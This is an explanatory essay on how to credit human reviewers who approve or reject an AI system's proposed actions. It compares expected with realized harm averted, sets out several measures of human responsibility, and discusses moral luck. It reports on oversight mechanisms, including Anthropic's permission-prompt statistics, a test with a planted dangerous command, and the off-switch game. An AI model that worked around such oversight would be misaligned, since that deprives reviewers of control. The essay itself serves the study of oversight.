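# Crediting Human Oversight of AI by Expected Harm Averted or by What Actually Happened

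## What is being measured when a human can reject an AI's proposal?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping a person in a position to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. In one common form, approval in advance, the system proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or paying an invoice, and carries it out only if a human reviewer approves. Organisations that pay for this reviewing want to know how much harm it prevents, but that is hard to measure because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done.

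The easiest thing to record is how often reviewers reject a proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these rates for Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI model writes software and can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans that the model lays out. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. Neither rate measures what the vetoes were worth, because the 3% of prompts that users refused could include every command that would have wiped a database, or none of them.

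### Counting options in bits

A more principled approach measures how much a choice narrows the possibilities. A choice that halves them is worth one bit, and one that leaves a quarter of them is worth two. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied this idea to anything that steers events toward a goal. He divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm. An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores log2(8/2) = 2 bits, and one that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20.

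This measure suits an agent that searches for something rare and good, whereas a veto removes something bad. Suppose an AI system could do any of 100 things, all equally likely, and the reviewer rules out the worst. The outcome will then be among the best 99, so her score is log2(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits. About 69 such vetoes would add up to one bit. Her score is the same whether she ruled out a clumsy sentence or an order to erase a hospital's records, because the calculation uses only the rank of the outcomes, not how much better or worse they are than each other.

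*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raises this objection in general form. Getting the second best of three outcomes ought to count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it barely beats the worst. The post tries to fix this with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the expected utility above that baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But anyone can make this score as low as they like by adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring. Yudkowsky had remarked that, with a utility function and known probabilities, one could grade a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is. That grade would take into account how good or bad the outcomes are, but it would still measure improbability rather than the amount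 of harm.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in some decision problem, meaning how much the news improves the decision. A measure can pass this test even if the stakes in that problem are nothing like those facing a human who reviews an AI's proposal. It seems simpler to start from the reviewer's own problem and ask what her veto changes.

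### The difference a rejection makes

The measurement compares what follows the reviewer's decision with what would have followed without it. The *baseline* is the assumption about what would have happened without the decision. The standard baseline is that the AI system carries out its proposal, but other baselines can change the result a good deal.

The *expected difference* is an average that one can form before anyone knows how things turn out. Write V for the value of what happens and I for the information available at a stated moment. Then

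expected difference = E[V after the decision | I] − E[V under the baseline | I]

where E[ … | I] is the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability given I. (Whose probabilities these should be is a separate dispute.)

The *realized outcome* is what in fact happens after the decision. The *realized difference* compares it with what would in fact have happened under the baseline:

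realized difference = V that followed the decision − V that would have followed under the baseline

After a reviewer rejects a proposal, the value that followed is on record, but the value that would have followed from accepting it usually is not. People often mistake the realized outcome for the realized difference. "She rejected it and nothing happened" describes only the outcome. The reviewer may have prevented a disaster, prevented a small gain or changed nothing, and the realized difference would vary accordingly.

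One example will serve throughout. A proposal has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1,000,000 and otherwise brings in $2,000. Rejecting it brings in nothing and costs nothing. Carrying it out is then worth 0.99 × 2,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −$8,020 on average, and so rejecting it has an expected difference of

0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 2,000 = +$8,020.

Rejecting the proposal loses $2,000 in the 99 cases out of 100 where it would have gone well, and saves $1,000,000 in the remaining case. The realized difference is therefore never the expected $8,020.

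| Decision | What the proposal does if it goes ahead | Realized outcome | Realized difference | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Gains $2,000 (99 in 100) | $0 | −$2,000 | +$8,020 |
| Reject | Loses $1,000,000 (1 in 100) | $0 | +$1,000,000 | +$8,020 |
| Approve | Gains $2,000 (99 in 100) | +$2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve | Loses $1,000,000 (1 in 100) | −$1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

The realized outcome of a rejection is $0 whether the proposal would have made or lost money, so an auditor who has only the company's books cannot tell a rejection that gave up a $2,000 gain from one that prevented a $1 million loss. The standard baseline is that the proposal goes ahead, so approving it counts as making no difference, even when the company then loses the million.

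The same numbers show the problem with bits more clearly than the hundred options did. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a version of the bits score that starts from a default distribution, the probabilities of what happens if the agent does nothing. The score is the negative logarithm of the default chance of doing at least as well as the agent did. A rejection secures $0, and the default chance of getting $0 or better is 99%, so the score is −log2(0.99), again about 0.0145 bits. If the possible loss shrinks from $1,000,000 to $100, the score stays the same, but rejecting the proposal becomes a mistake, with an expected difference of 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 2,000 = −$1,979. The score is therefore of little use for judging reviewers, because it can be the same for a sensible veto and a foolish one.

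Outcome differences need a unit, which here is dollars. Harm to health or privacy would need some other scale. The choice of zero point does not matter, because a constant added to every outcome cancels in the subtraction. Changing the size of the unit multiplies every difference by the same factor, so comparisons between reviewers do not change.

The expected difference is not a new invention for AI. It is ordinary decision theory, and it already appears in a well-known model of AI oversight. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it proceed, which is worth U to her, or switches it off, which is worth zero. U may be negative, and the robot does not know it for sure. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U.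 The expected gain from waiting, compared with acting at once, is

E[−U × (1 − π(U))].

This is the expected difference her veto makes with "carried out" as the baseline, averaged over everything she might do. The paper's full expression also compares waiting with the robot switching itself off, and takes the smaller of the two gains. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a model in which an AI system chooses between acting alone and asking, reduces to the off-switch game if the human always oversees when asked and oversight ends in either the proposed action or shutdown. Both conditions hold when a reviewer sees every proposal and can only say yes or no.

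In the off-switch game, the human knows U when she decides. If the reviewer in the example could likewise foresee which proposals would end in the loss, she would reject only those, and her veto would be worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 per proposal. A reviewer who knows only the odds and rejects every proposal achieves $8,020. The $1,980 difference is the average gain she gives up because she cannot tell the good proposals from the bad.

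### Expected difference and luck

The gap between the two measures deserves a name. Call it the *luck component*:

luck component = realized difference − expected difference

or, turned around, realized difference = expected difference + luck component. For a rejection in the example the luck component is −2,000 − 8,020 = −$10,020 in 99 cases of 100, and 1,000,000 − 8,020 = +$991,980 in the other. Weighted by their probabilities these come to −$9,919.80 and +$9,919.80, which cancel exactly.

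The cancellation is general. Before the outcome is known, the average of the realized difference, taken with the probabilities in I, just is the expected difference. Subtract one from the other and zero remains. A hundred rejections of which exactly one forestalls the loss bring a total realized difference of 1,000,000 − 99 × 2,000 = $802,000, and that is a hundred times $8,020. (Real batches of a hundred stray far from this total, and how far is a question about the example's variance.)

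All of this depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose the true chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer's 1% is an overestimate. A rejection then has an average realized difference of 0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 2,000 = −$998. That is $9,018 below the $8,020 she expected, and the average gap stays the same however many proposals she rejects. Counting this shortfall as bad luck would hide the error in her estimate. She could overestimate the chance of the loss and still be right to reject, as long as the true chance is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

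The two measures have the same average but can differ in individual cases. In this example they differ for every rejection, and in 99 of 100 rejections they have opposite signs. A manager who ranks reviewers by expected difference will approve of each rejection, while one who could see the realized differences would find many small losses and a rare, enormous gain. The measures are equal in a given case only when the difference was certain beforehand. Under the standard baseline this is true of every approval, because approving a proposal changes nothing, however uncertain the proposal's outcome.

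### What "credit" can mean

A reviewer's "credit" may mean how much control she had, how well she decided, or how much praise she deserves, and the example shows that these can differ.

A reviewer's control is how much depended on her, and an outcome difference is a natural measure of it. But control takes no skill. A reviewer who decides by coin toss on proposals like the one in the example achieves an expected difference of $4,010 per proposal, because the proposals are bad on average and she rejects half of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly observe that if the human presses their robot's switch at random, without regard to U, waiting for her is never better than the best the robot could do on its own. In the example, the best it could do on its own is drop the proposal, which averages $0, while waiting for the coin toss averages −$4,010.

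The quality of a reviewer's decision depends on what she knew and what other choices she had. In the example, approving the proposal is worth $8,020 less on average than the better choice. This shortfall is the same whether the $2,000 arrives, as it does in 99 cases out of 100, or the money is lost. The difference from the baseline doesn't reflect the shortfall, because that difference is zero for an approval. If sound evidence instead puts the chance of the loss at 1 in 10,000, approval is worth about $1,900 on average and is the right decision, even if the million is then lost.

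Anthropic ran an experiment that could measure only the quality of people's decisions. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, 13.6%, rejected it. Approving the prompt would not have run the command, so the rejections averted no damage and their realized difference was zero. They are still evidence about how well people spot danger when a prompt looks like all the others. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely paid testers in a made-up environment behave like developers with their own files at risk.

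Praise and blame also depend on facts that none of these figures include. Two reviewers might reject the same proposal, one after studying the system's logs for an hour and the other because she rejects everything that arrives after five o'clock. The expected difference is the same for both if it is calculated from the same information, and so is the realized difference, but few people would praise them equally. Blame can also belong to someone other than the reviewer. If engineers knew that the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 but told a reviewer it was 1 in 10,000, and she approved the proposal, her decision was reasonable given what she had been told, and the engineers are at fault.

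## How do existing measures of human contribution treat expectations and results?

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure what a person adds to decisions made with an AI system. Some are for designers planning a system, and others are for investigators studying an accident. This difference in purpose does not determine whether a measure uses expectations or results. An investigator, for example, can judge a past decision by what the person knew at the time rather than by how it turned out. Several of the measures also leave out how much harm was at stake, so they measure neither the expected nor the realized difference in harm.

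### Shares of control

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of what a human and a machine do together comes from the human alone. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. Write Z for the action that finally takes place and Y for everything the automation observed, concluded and recommended. The human's share of responsibility is

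Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand and H(Z | Y) is what remains for someone who already knows Y. A share of 0 means that the automation settles the action completely and the human adds nothing of her own. A share of 1 means that knowing Y does not help at all to predict the action, so whatever decides it comes from her.

Suppose a system labels half of its cases "safe" and half "dangerous", and the operator goes against one in ten labels of each kind. Without the label, her action has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. With the label, about 0.47 bits remain, so her share is 47%. Her share is the same whether all of her departures from the label correct the system's errors or all of them are mistakes.

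Entropy depends on how probable the actions are, not on what they lead to. Counting bits for a veto has the same limitation. Douer and Meyer do use payoffs in their main application, a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and lets an operator decide whether to attack. The payoffs determine how much evidence a rational operator wants before she attacks. But they matter only through a ratio: what she gains by sparing a harmless object instead of attacking it, divided by what she gains by attacking a real target instead of missing it. If every payoff becomes a thousand times larger, the ratio stays the same, so her choices and her share do too.

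The share gives odd results for a reviewer who approves or rejects proposals. On the earlier proposal, with its 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, a reviewer who decides by coin toss has a share of 100%, because nothing in the system predicts the toss. A reviewer who rejects every such proposal does twice as well in expected dollars, but her action is certain, so H(Z) is zero and her share is zero divided by zero.

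This is less damaging for Douer and Meyer's purpose, which was to help designers notice when a human "in the loop" has only a nominal role. In their weapon model, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero when the system is three times as good. Such an operator may be blamed for failures she could hardly influence. But a larger share is not necessarily better. When the system is three times as good, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if she weighs the possible outcomes very differently from the designers, because she then relies less on the better detector.

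The ResQu share averages uncertainty about actions over future cases. It does not include expected or actual harm.

### Judging a single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from a trader's unauthorized deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign when they disregard a warning and something bad follows.

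The entropy ratio works for a long run of past decisions but not for one, because a single event does not reveal how often the person would have acted differently. Douer and Meyer therefore add two measures for single events. The information share estimates how much of the basis for the decision came from the person's own observations and how much from the system. The other measure, reasonability, compares the action she chose with the best one available:

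reasonability = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

Here U is expected utility, given what she knew when she decided. Reasonability is 1 for the best action and falls toward 0 as the chosen action gets worse.

In the paper's numerical example, a system sorts objects into signals, which the person should accept, and noise, which she should reject. One object in five is a signal. Accepting a signal or rejecting noise earns 10 points, accepting noise loses 10, and rejecting a signal loses 20. The system reports a signal, which alone would make a signal 72% likely. But the person has seen strong evidence of noise, which alone would put the chance of a signal at 1%. The best combination of the two puts it at 8% (about 7% with the rounded inputs printed in the paper), and either figure favors rejecting the object. She disregards the system and rejects the object, but it turns out to be a signal,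 and she loses 20 points.

The expected values at the moment of choice were

accept: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

reject: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

so rejecting was 100% reasonable, and accepting would have scored about one in nine million. The loss of 20 enters the calculation only as something that had an 8% chance of happening. If the object had been noise, both scores would be exactly the same. So would the information share, which is 79%. The decision rested mostly on the person's own observation, and it was the right one on the evidence, even though it turned out badly.

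In this example, "reject" means treating the system's signal as noise, as a bank clerk does when she dismisses a fraud alert, and the harm comes from her not acting. A reviewer who rejects an AI's proposal stops an action and risks losing the good it would have done. One can compare expected values in both settings, but the person in this example loses 20 by missing an alarm, not by vetoing something useful.

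Reasonability depends on the unit of utility, a weakness the expected difference does not share. Approving the million-dollar proposal is worth $8,020 less on average than rejecting it. With utility in dollars, the reasonability of approving is e^−8020, which is practically zero. With utility in millions of dollars, the gap is 0.00802 and approving is 99% reasonable. The best action scores 100% in any unit and the ranking of actions stays the same, but a score such as "60% reasonable" means little until someone has justified the unit.

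Experiments on AI advice commonly count people's reliance on an AI as appropriate if they accept its recommendation when it is correct and reject it when it is not. The person in Douer and Meyer's example would fail this standard. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls it *outcome-graded reliance* and makes two objections to it. One is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. Under this standard, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world would have chosen inappropriately if the treatment happened to fail.

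They also object that the standard is nondeterministic, meaning that the same decision can receive different grades. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, and the AI advises that the borrower is unlikely to default on either loan. If the lender follows this advice both times, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, then under the standard the lender relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once. The lender could have done better only by luck, because the applications were identical.

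Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and not otherwise. This leaves open what she should base that expectation on. Suppose she is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. She is unsure about a case and follows the AI, but this is the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong. Her reliance is inappropriate when graded by outcome but appropriate when graded by strategy. The strategy grade seems clearly better, since over 100,000 such cases she could expect to make 40,000 mistakes on her own and one by following the AI.

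Luck evens out over many decisions, but even a long record of outcome-graded reliance does not show how good the decisions were. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and classify the other images themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% correct and Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, yet both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld recommend measuring the performance of the human and AI together instead.

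Strategy grading can also misjudge a reviewer. Fok and Weld say the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to have the correct answer. The million-dollar proposal turns out well 99 times in 100, so a reviewer who follows this rule will approve it, at an average cost of $8,020. The rule works when all mistakes are equally bad, but when some are worse than others, "doing better" has to mean a better average payoff.

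### Average payoffs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make that change. They assume that one knows what the human would have decided without the AI, and they compare three average payoffs. The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the human's own judgement. The *rational benchmark* is the best that anyone could achieve by choosing between the AI and the human case by case, with all the information on show. Between the two lies the most that collaboration can add. The third payoff is what real people achieved. (The rational baseline is not the baseline used for the expected difference.)

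People usually fall short of the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they imagine a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the rational person's payoff, and discrimination loss is the rational person's payoff minus the real person's. They express both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark.

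The method fits proposals well. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 990 would gain $2,000 each and ten would lose $1,000,000 each. The AI recommends approving all of them, and the reviewer, unaided, would reject them all. A warning in the system's logs marks 100 of the proposals, including all ten bad ones. Approving everything averages −$8,020 per proposal and rejecting everything averages $0, so the rational baseline is $0. The benchmark is to reject the 100 marked proposals and approve the other 900, which averages $1,800 per proposal.

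A cautious reviewer rejects the 100 marked proposals and 100 harmless ones. She averages $1,600, so her reliance loss is 200/1,800, or 11%, and her discrimination loss is zero. A careless reviewer also rejects 100 proposals, which is the right number, but approves one of the ten bad ones and rejects a harmless one in its place. She averages (899 × 2,000 − 1,000,000)/1,000 = $798. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 1,002/1,800, or 56%.

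Compared with letting every proposal go ahead, the careless reviewer is worth 798 + 8,020 = $8,818 per proposal. A flat ban on such proposals would provide $8,020 of that without any reviewer.

Guo and colleagues used this split to reinterpret a well-regarded experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In the experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations of its answers brought no measurable improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical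 of the AI in general would have addressed the smaller problem.

This framework uses results from many cases to estimate averages, so one unlucky case has little effect. Hindsight can still affect the benchmark, though. If every case in the data is unique, there are no similar cases from which to work out the odds. Guo and colleagues' upper estimate of the benchmark then treats the frequencies in the data as the true odds, so the imaginary rational person in effect knows every answer. A reviewer who knew only the 1% odds and rejected every million-dollar proposal would then appear to fall short by the $1,980 that only someone with foresight could earn. Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate for their main results and report that another estimate, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions.

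### Blame and the alternative

To blame someone for an outcome, one usually has to say what would have happened if she had acted differently. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, do this both for averages and for particular events. They describe a decision system with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on chance. One can change a policy in the equations and calculate what would follow. The blameworthiness of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

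blameworthiness = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

They then reduce this figure if a makes decisions cheaper than a′ would.

This is an expectation, but it accounts only for how likely the outcome is. Approving the million-dollar proposal instead of rejecting it has a blameworthiness of 0.01 for the loss, and the figure would be the same if the loss were $100. The figure also depends on which outcome counts as bad. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin suggest "a wrong decision". If that means wrong in hindsight, rejecting the proposal is wrong 99 times in 100 and approving it only once, so the sensible veto has a blameworthiness of 0.98.

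For particular bad outcomes, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether the same thing would have happened if a human had made every decision alone. If not, the outcome was avoidable. This is close to a realized difference, which they can observe only because their study of chest X-rays replaces the doctor with a neural network that can read every image. A weaker network looks for pneumonia and refers the images it classifies with low confidence to this stronger one. The F1 score, which combines how many pneumonia diagnoses are right with how many pneumonia cases are found, was 0.896 when the stronger network read every image and 0.831 under the referral arrangement. They report the drop as blameworthiness, although F1 is not a probability and so does not strictly fit their definition.

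Of the 158 errors that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin count, the stand-in doctor would have avoided 73. The other 85 would have happened even with the doctor's help, and in 83 of those the weaker network had not asked for it. The researchers still hold the network and the designers of its referral rule responsible for the 83, because they think a responsible AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking. They therefore judge responsibility by whether asking is good policy, even when explaining particular results.

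Other work gives people credit even when their own action made no difference. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier "pivotality" model that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. Suppose two reviewers both reject a proposal and one rejection is enough to stop it. The realized difference for each reviewer is zero, because the other's rejection would have stopped the proposal anyway. But each would have been decisive if the other had approved, so N is 1 and each gets a half. Douer and Meyer decided against using the model to design systems because it needs a known set of actions and a known outcome, which a designer does not have.

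The table applies several of these measures to a reviewer who approves the million-dollar proposal. Only outcome-graded reliance and case-by-case attribution change with the result.

| Measure | The proposal gains $2,000 | The proposal loses $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonability, with utility in dollars | About 0% | About 0% |
| Outcome-graded reliance | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
| Strategy-graded reliance, by chance of being correct | Appropriate | Appropriate |
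| Average payoff lost compared with rejecting | $8,020 | $8,020 |
| Blameworthiness for the loss, compared with rejecting | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Case-by-case attribution, compared with rejecting | No loss to attribute | Avoidable |

### Oversight as risk reduction

Lawyers and regulators tend to start from the purpose of oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also takes risk mitigation as the main objective and names four conditions a person must meet to achieve it: they must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

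A reviewer can meet these conditions before anything has gone right or wrong, so "risk" here is closer to expectations than to results. But a reviewer can meet them and still expect to avert little harm. An attentive, well-informed reviewer with a working stop button could be equally effective, in this sense, over a system that proposes something dangerous every day and over one that hardly ever does, though she can expect to avert much more harm with the first. And the reviewer who rejects everything that arrives after five o'clock may avert a good deal of expected harm but fail the condition on intentions.

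Sterz and colleagues say that oversight can be more or less effective, but they give no scale for measuring this and leave tools for auditing oversight to future work. They defend the vagueness on the grounds that different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. This seems fair for a definition that courts and standards bodies must apply to very different systems, but it does not help a company compare two reviewers.

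The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to something one could calculate. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity and assesses its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system.

The definition does not say how to combine likelihood and severity, the two components of expected harm, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose reviewing cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, but engineers come to rely on the reviewers and drop other precautions, so that an accident now costs $3 million instead of $1 million. The expected loss rises from $10,000 to $15,000. The definition also does not say how to estimate likelihood. A company could base its estimate on what its reviewers knew when they decided, or it could count accidents before and after it hired them, which would make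 the measure depend on results.

Both groups define success by the risk or harm that oversight reduces. Taken literally, these definitions would favour a reviewer who rejects everything. In the case of the 1,000 proposals, rejecting everything would be no safer than rejecting only the 100 marked ones, and it would give up $1,800 per proposal. Neither group wants this. Sterz and colleagues expect the overseer to weigh the interests of users and others affected. Gaube and colleagues describe a very demanding form of oversight, "synergy", in which people also reduce the risks of their own interventions by trusting the AI where it works well. Measuring this kind of oversight would require putting the benefits that a rejection gives up on the same scale as the harm it prevents.

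## Is it unfair to credit a reviewer by results that were partly luck?

Ruth and Sonia review AI proposals for the same company. Each approves a proposal like the one in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, and they have identical evidence. Ruth's proposal earns $2,000, while Sonia's loses $1,000,000. Only Sonia will have to explain her decision to the board, although both made the same mistake, which costs $8,020 on average.

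Suppose instead that both reject. Months later, engineers replay the two proposals in a copy of the company's systems and find that Ruth's would have earned $2,000 and Sonia's would have lost the million. The realized difference is −$2,000 for Ruth and +$1,000,000 for Sonia, although the expected difference was the same for both. If the company pays a bonus for damage prevented, only Sonia will get it.

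It seems unfair to blame Sonia more in the first case and to praise her more in the second. But the two cases are problems for different measures, because the two approvals differ only in the realized outcome and the two rejections differ only in the realized difference.

### The problem of moral luck

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this worry famous in papers in 1976, under the name *moral luck*. In *Moral Luck: A Postscript* (1993), Williams wrote that he had expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Part of the point of morality, as people usually conceive of it, is to shelter people from luck. It is strange to think that someone could be unlucky in how much blame she deserves, the way she could be unlucky in her health or income.

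This conception rests on the *Control Principle*, that we should judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds a corollary, that we ought not to judge two people differently if they differ only in things outside their control. Ordinary excuses fit the principle. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her when you learn that someone pushed her. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them kills a dog that runs in front of the car, few people think worse of that driver than of the other.

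Other everyday judgments violate the principle. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. His negligence is the same either way, and he has no control over where children run. Nagel denies that the harsher verdict is just shock after the event, because people can often state it beforehand. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs up the stairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

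Nagel distinguishes several kinds of luck that affect such judgments. *Resultant luck* is luck in how one's actions turn out, and it is what separates Ruth from Sonia. *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations one has to face. *Constitutive luck* is luck in one's temperament and abilities. (A fourth kind, luck in how earlier events determine what one does, is essentially the problem of free will.)

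Applied to reviewers, the Control Principle gives a short argument against crediting them by results:

1. A reviewer's credit should depend only on what she controls.
2. Once she has decided, she does not control the result.
3. So the result should not change her credit.

Here "credit" means praise or blame. Philosophers have challenged both premises, and some who accept them think that the conclusion needs a qualification.

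### Does credit depend only on what she controls?

Adam Smith thought something like the first premise was obvious. In *Of the Influence of Fortune upon the Sentiments of Mankind*, part of his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he divides an action into the intention behind it, the movement of the body, and the consequences. For a reviewer, these would be her reasons for rejecting a proposal, her click on the button, and whatever the company gains or loses. Smith argues that only the intention can be the basis for praise or blame. He admits that people accept this rule in the abstract but hardly ever feel that way about particular cases.

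The philosopher David Enoch supports Smith's side with a case from sport, in an argument summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how rational her choice was from the probabilities available to her, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks moral assessment can work the same way, and that we have a reason to want it to, because how well people handle the circumstances they are given predicts their future conduct better than one result does. This reason applies readily to reviewers. A company deciding whom to keep would learn the same thing about Ruth's judgement as about Sonia's, since it already knows that they had the same evidence and made the same decisions.

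The first premise would rule out too much as a basis for credit. Sonia's decision depended on her attention and patience, which depended in turn on her temperament and upbringing, and she chose neither of those. If credit may depend only on what she controls, it can't depend on her attention or patience either. Nagel follows this reasoning until the part of a person left to praise or blame shrinks to an "extensionless point", and he offers no solution. It would be absurd for a company to give an attentive reviewer no credit for her care because she was born careful.

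Most philosophers in the debate therefore accept that luck in character and circumstances can affect how much praise or blame someone deserves, but deny that luck in results can. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, argues that fairness doesn't justify this distinction. He compares three women with the same character. One drives home drunk from a party and kills a pedestrian. Another drives home just as drunk and hits nobody. The third would have driven home drunk too, but she missed the party because her employer called her in to work. On the popular view, the two drivers are equally blameworthy and the woman at work is less so, although the three differ only by luck.

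Defenders of the popular view might say that the driver who hits nobody at least did something the woman at work did not do, and that the driver had a fair chance to avoid doing it. Hartman agrees, but replies that the same is true of the driver who kills. The death depended on her free choices, and she had a fair chance to avoid it by not drinking or by arranging a ride home. He thinks luck in results is, if anything, fairer than luck in circumstances, because people can usually avoid bad results by not doing things that foreseeably risk them, but often cannot choose which temptations they meet.

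This argument weakens the charge that it is unfair to blame Sonia more for her approval, since she could have avoided all risk of the loss by rejecting. But it leaves open whether she is more blameworthy than Ruth, because Hartman's two conditions, that the event depended on her and that she had a fair chance to avoid it, are only necessary for blame. Michael Moore's argument, which Hartman also discusses, would establish more. Moore reasons that if luck in results made no difference to blame, no other luck could either. Since some other luck does make a difference, he concludes that luck in results does too. As Hartman objects, this assumes that no kind of luck differs morally from any other.

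Luck in results is also plausibly different from luck in character and circumstances. The philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López has argued that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible at all without it. Nobody fully chooses their character or circumstances, so we could not praise or blame anyone without accepting luck in both. But we could ignore results and still judge decisions. Hartman replies that Rivera-López has to defend this rule rather than assume it. Still, the distinction fits the assessment of reviewers quite well, because an assessor has to take reviewers as they are but can score their decisions without knowing how things turned out.

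Sonia was at fault when she approved. Suppose instead that sound evidence had put the chance of the loss at 1 in 10,000, so that approving was right, and the million was lost anyway. Rejecting would have been a mistake, so she had no blameless way to avoid the risk. She resembles a truck driver in Nagel's essay who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel terrible, a feeling Williams called *agent-regret*, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. Michael Otsuka thinks bad results can make people more blameworthy, but only if they could have avoided blame altogether and knowingly took a risk they should not have taken. On his view, nobody should hold a loss against a reviewer who decided well.

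In Nagel's own, harsher account of ordinary judgement, the result of a decision made under uncertainty can even change the verdict on the person from praise to blame. Russia's Decembrists, who persuaded troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishment of those troops. Nagel also says it seems rational to subtract what happened after the choice and judge the decision in light of the probabilities, as we do when we credit a reviewer by the expected difference.

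### Does the reviewer control the result?

The second premise is true of approvals, because once Sonia has approved a proposal, she doesn't control whether the company gains or loses. But when she rejects one, she controls the realized outcome completely, because rejection guarantees that it will be $0. She still doesn't control what the proposal would have done, which is the other half of the realized difference.

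The premise also assumes that she could not have told the two proposals apart. Suppose ten minutes with the system's logs would have revealed a warning about Sonia's proposal and nothing about Ruth's. Then Sonia did have some control over whether the company lost the million. But if neither of them checked the logs, they were equally careless, and it was still luck that only Sonia had a warning to miss.

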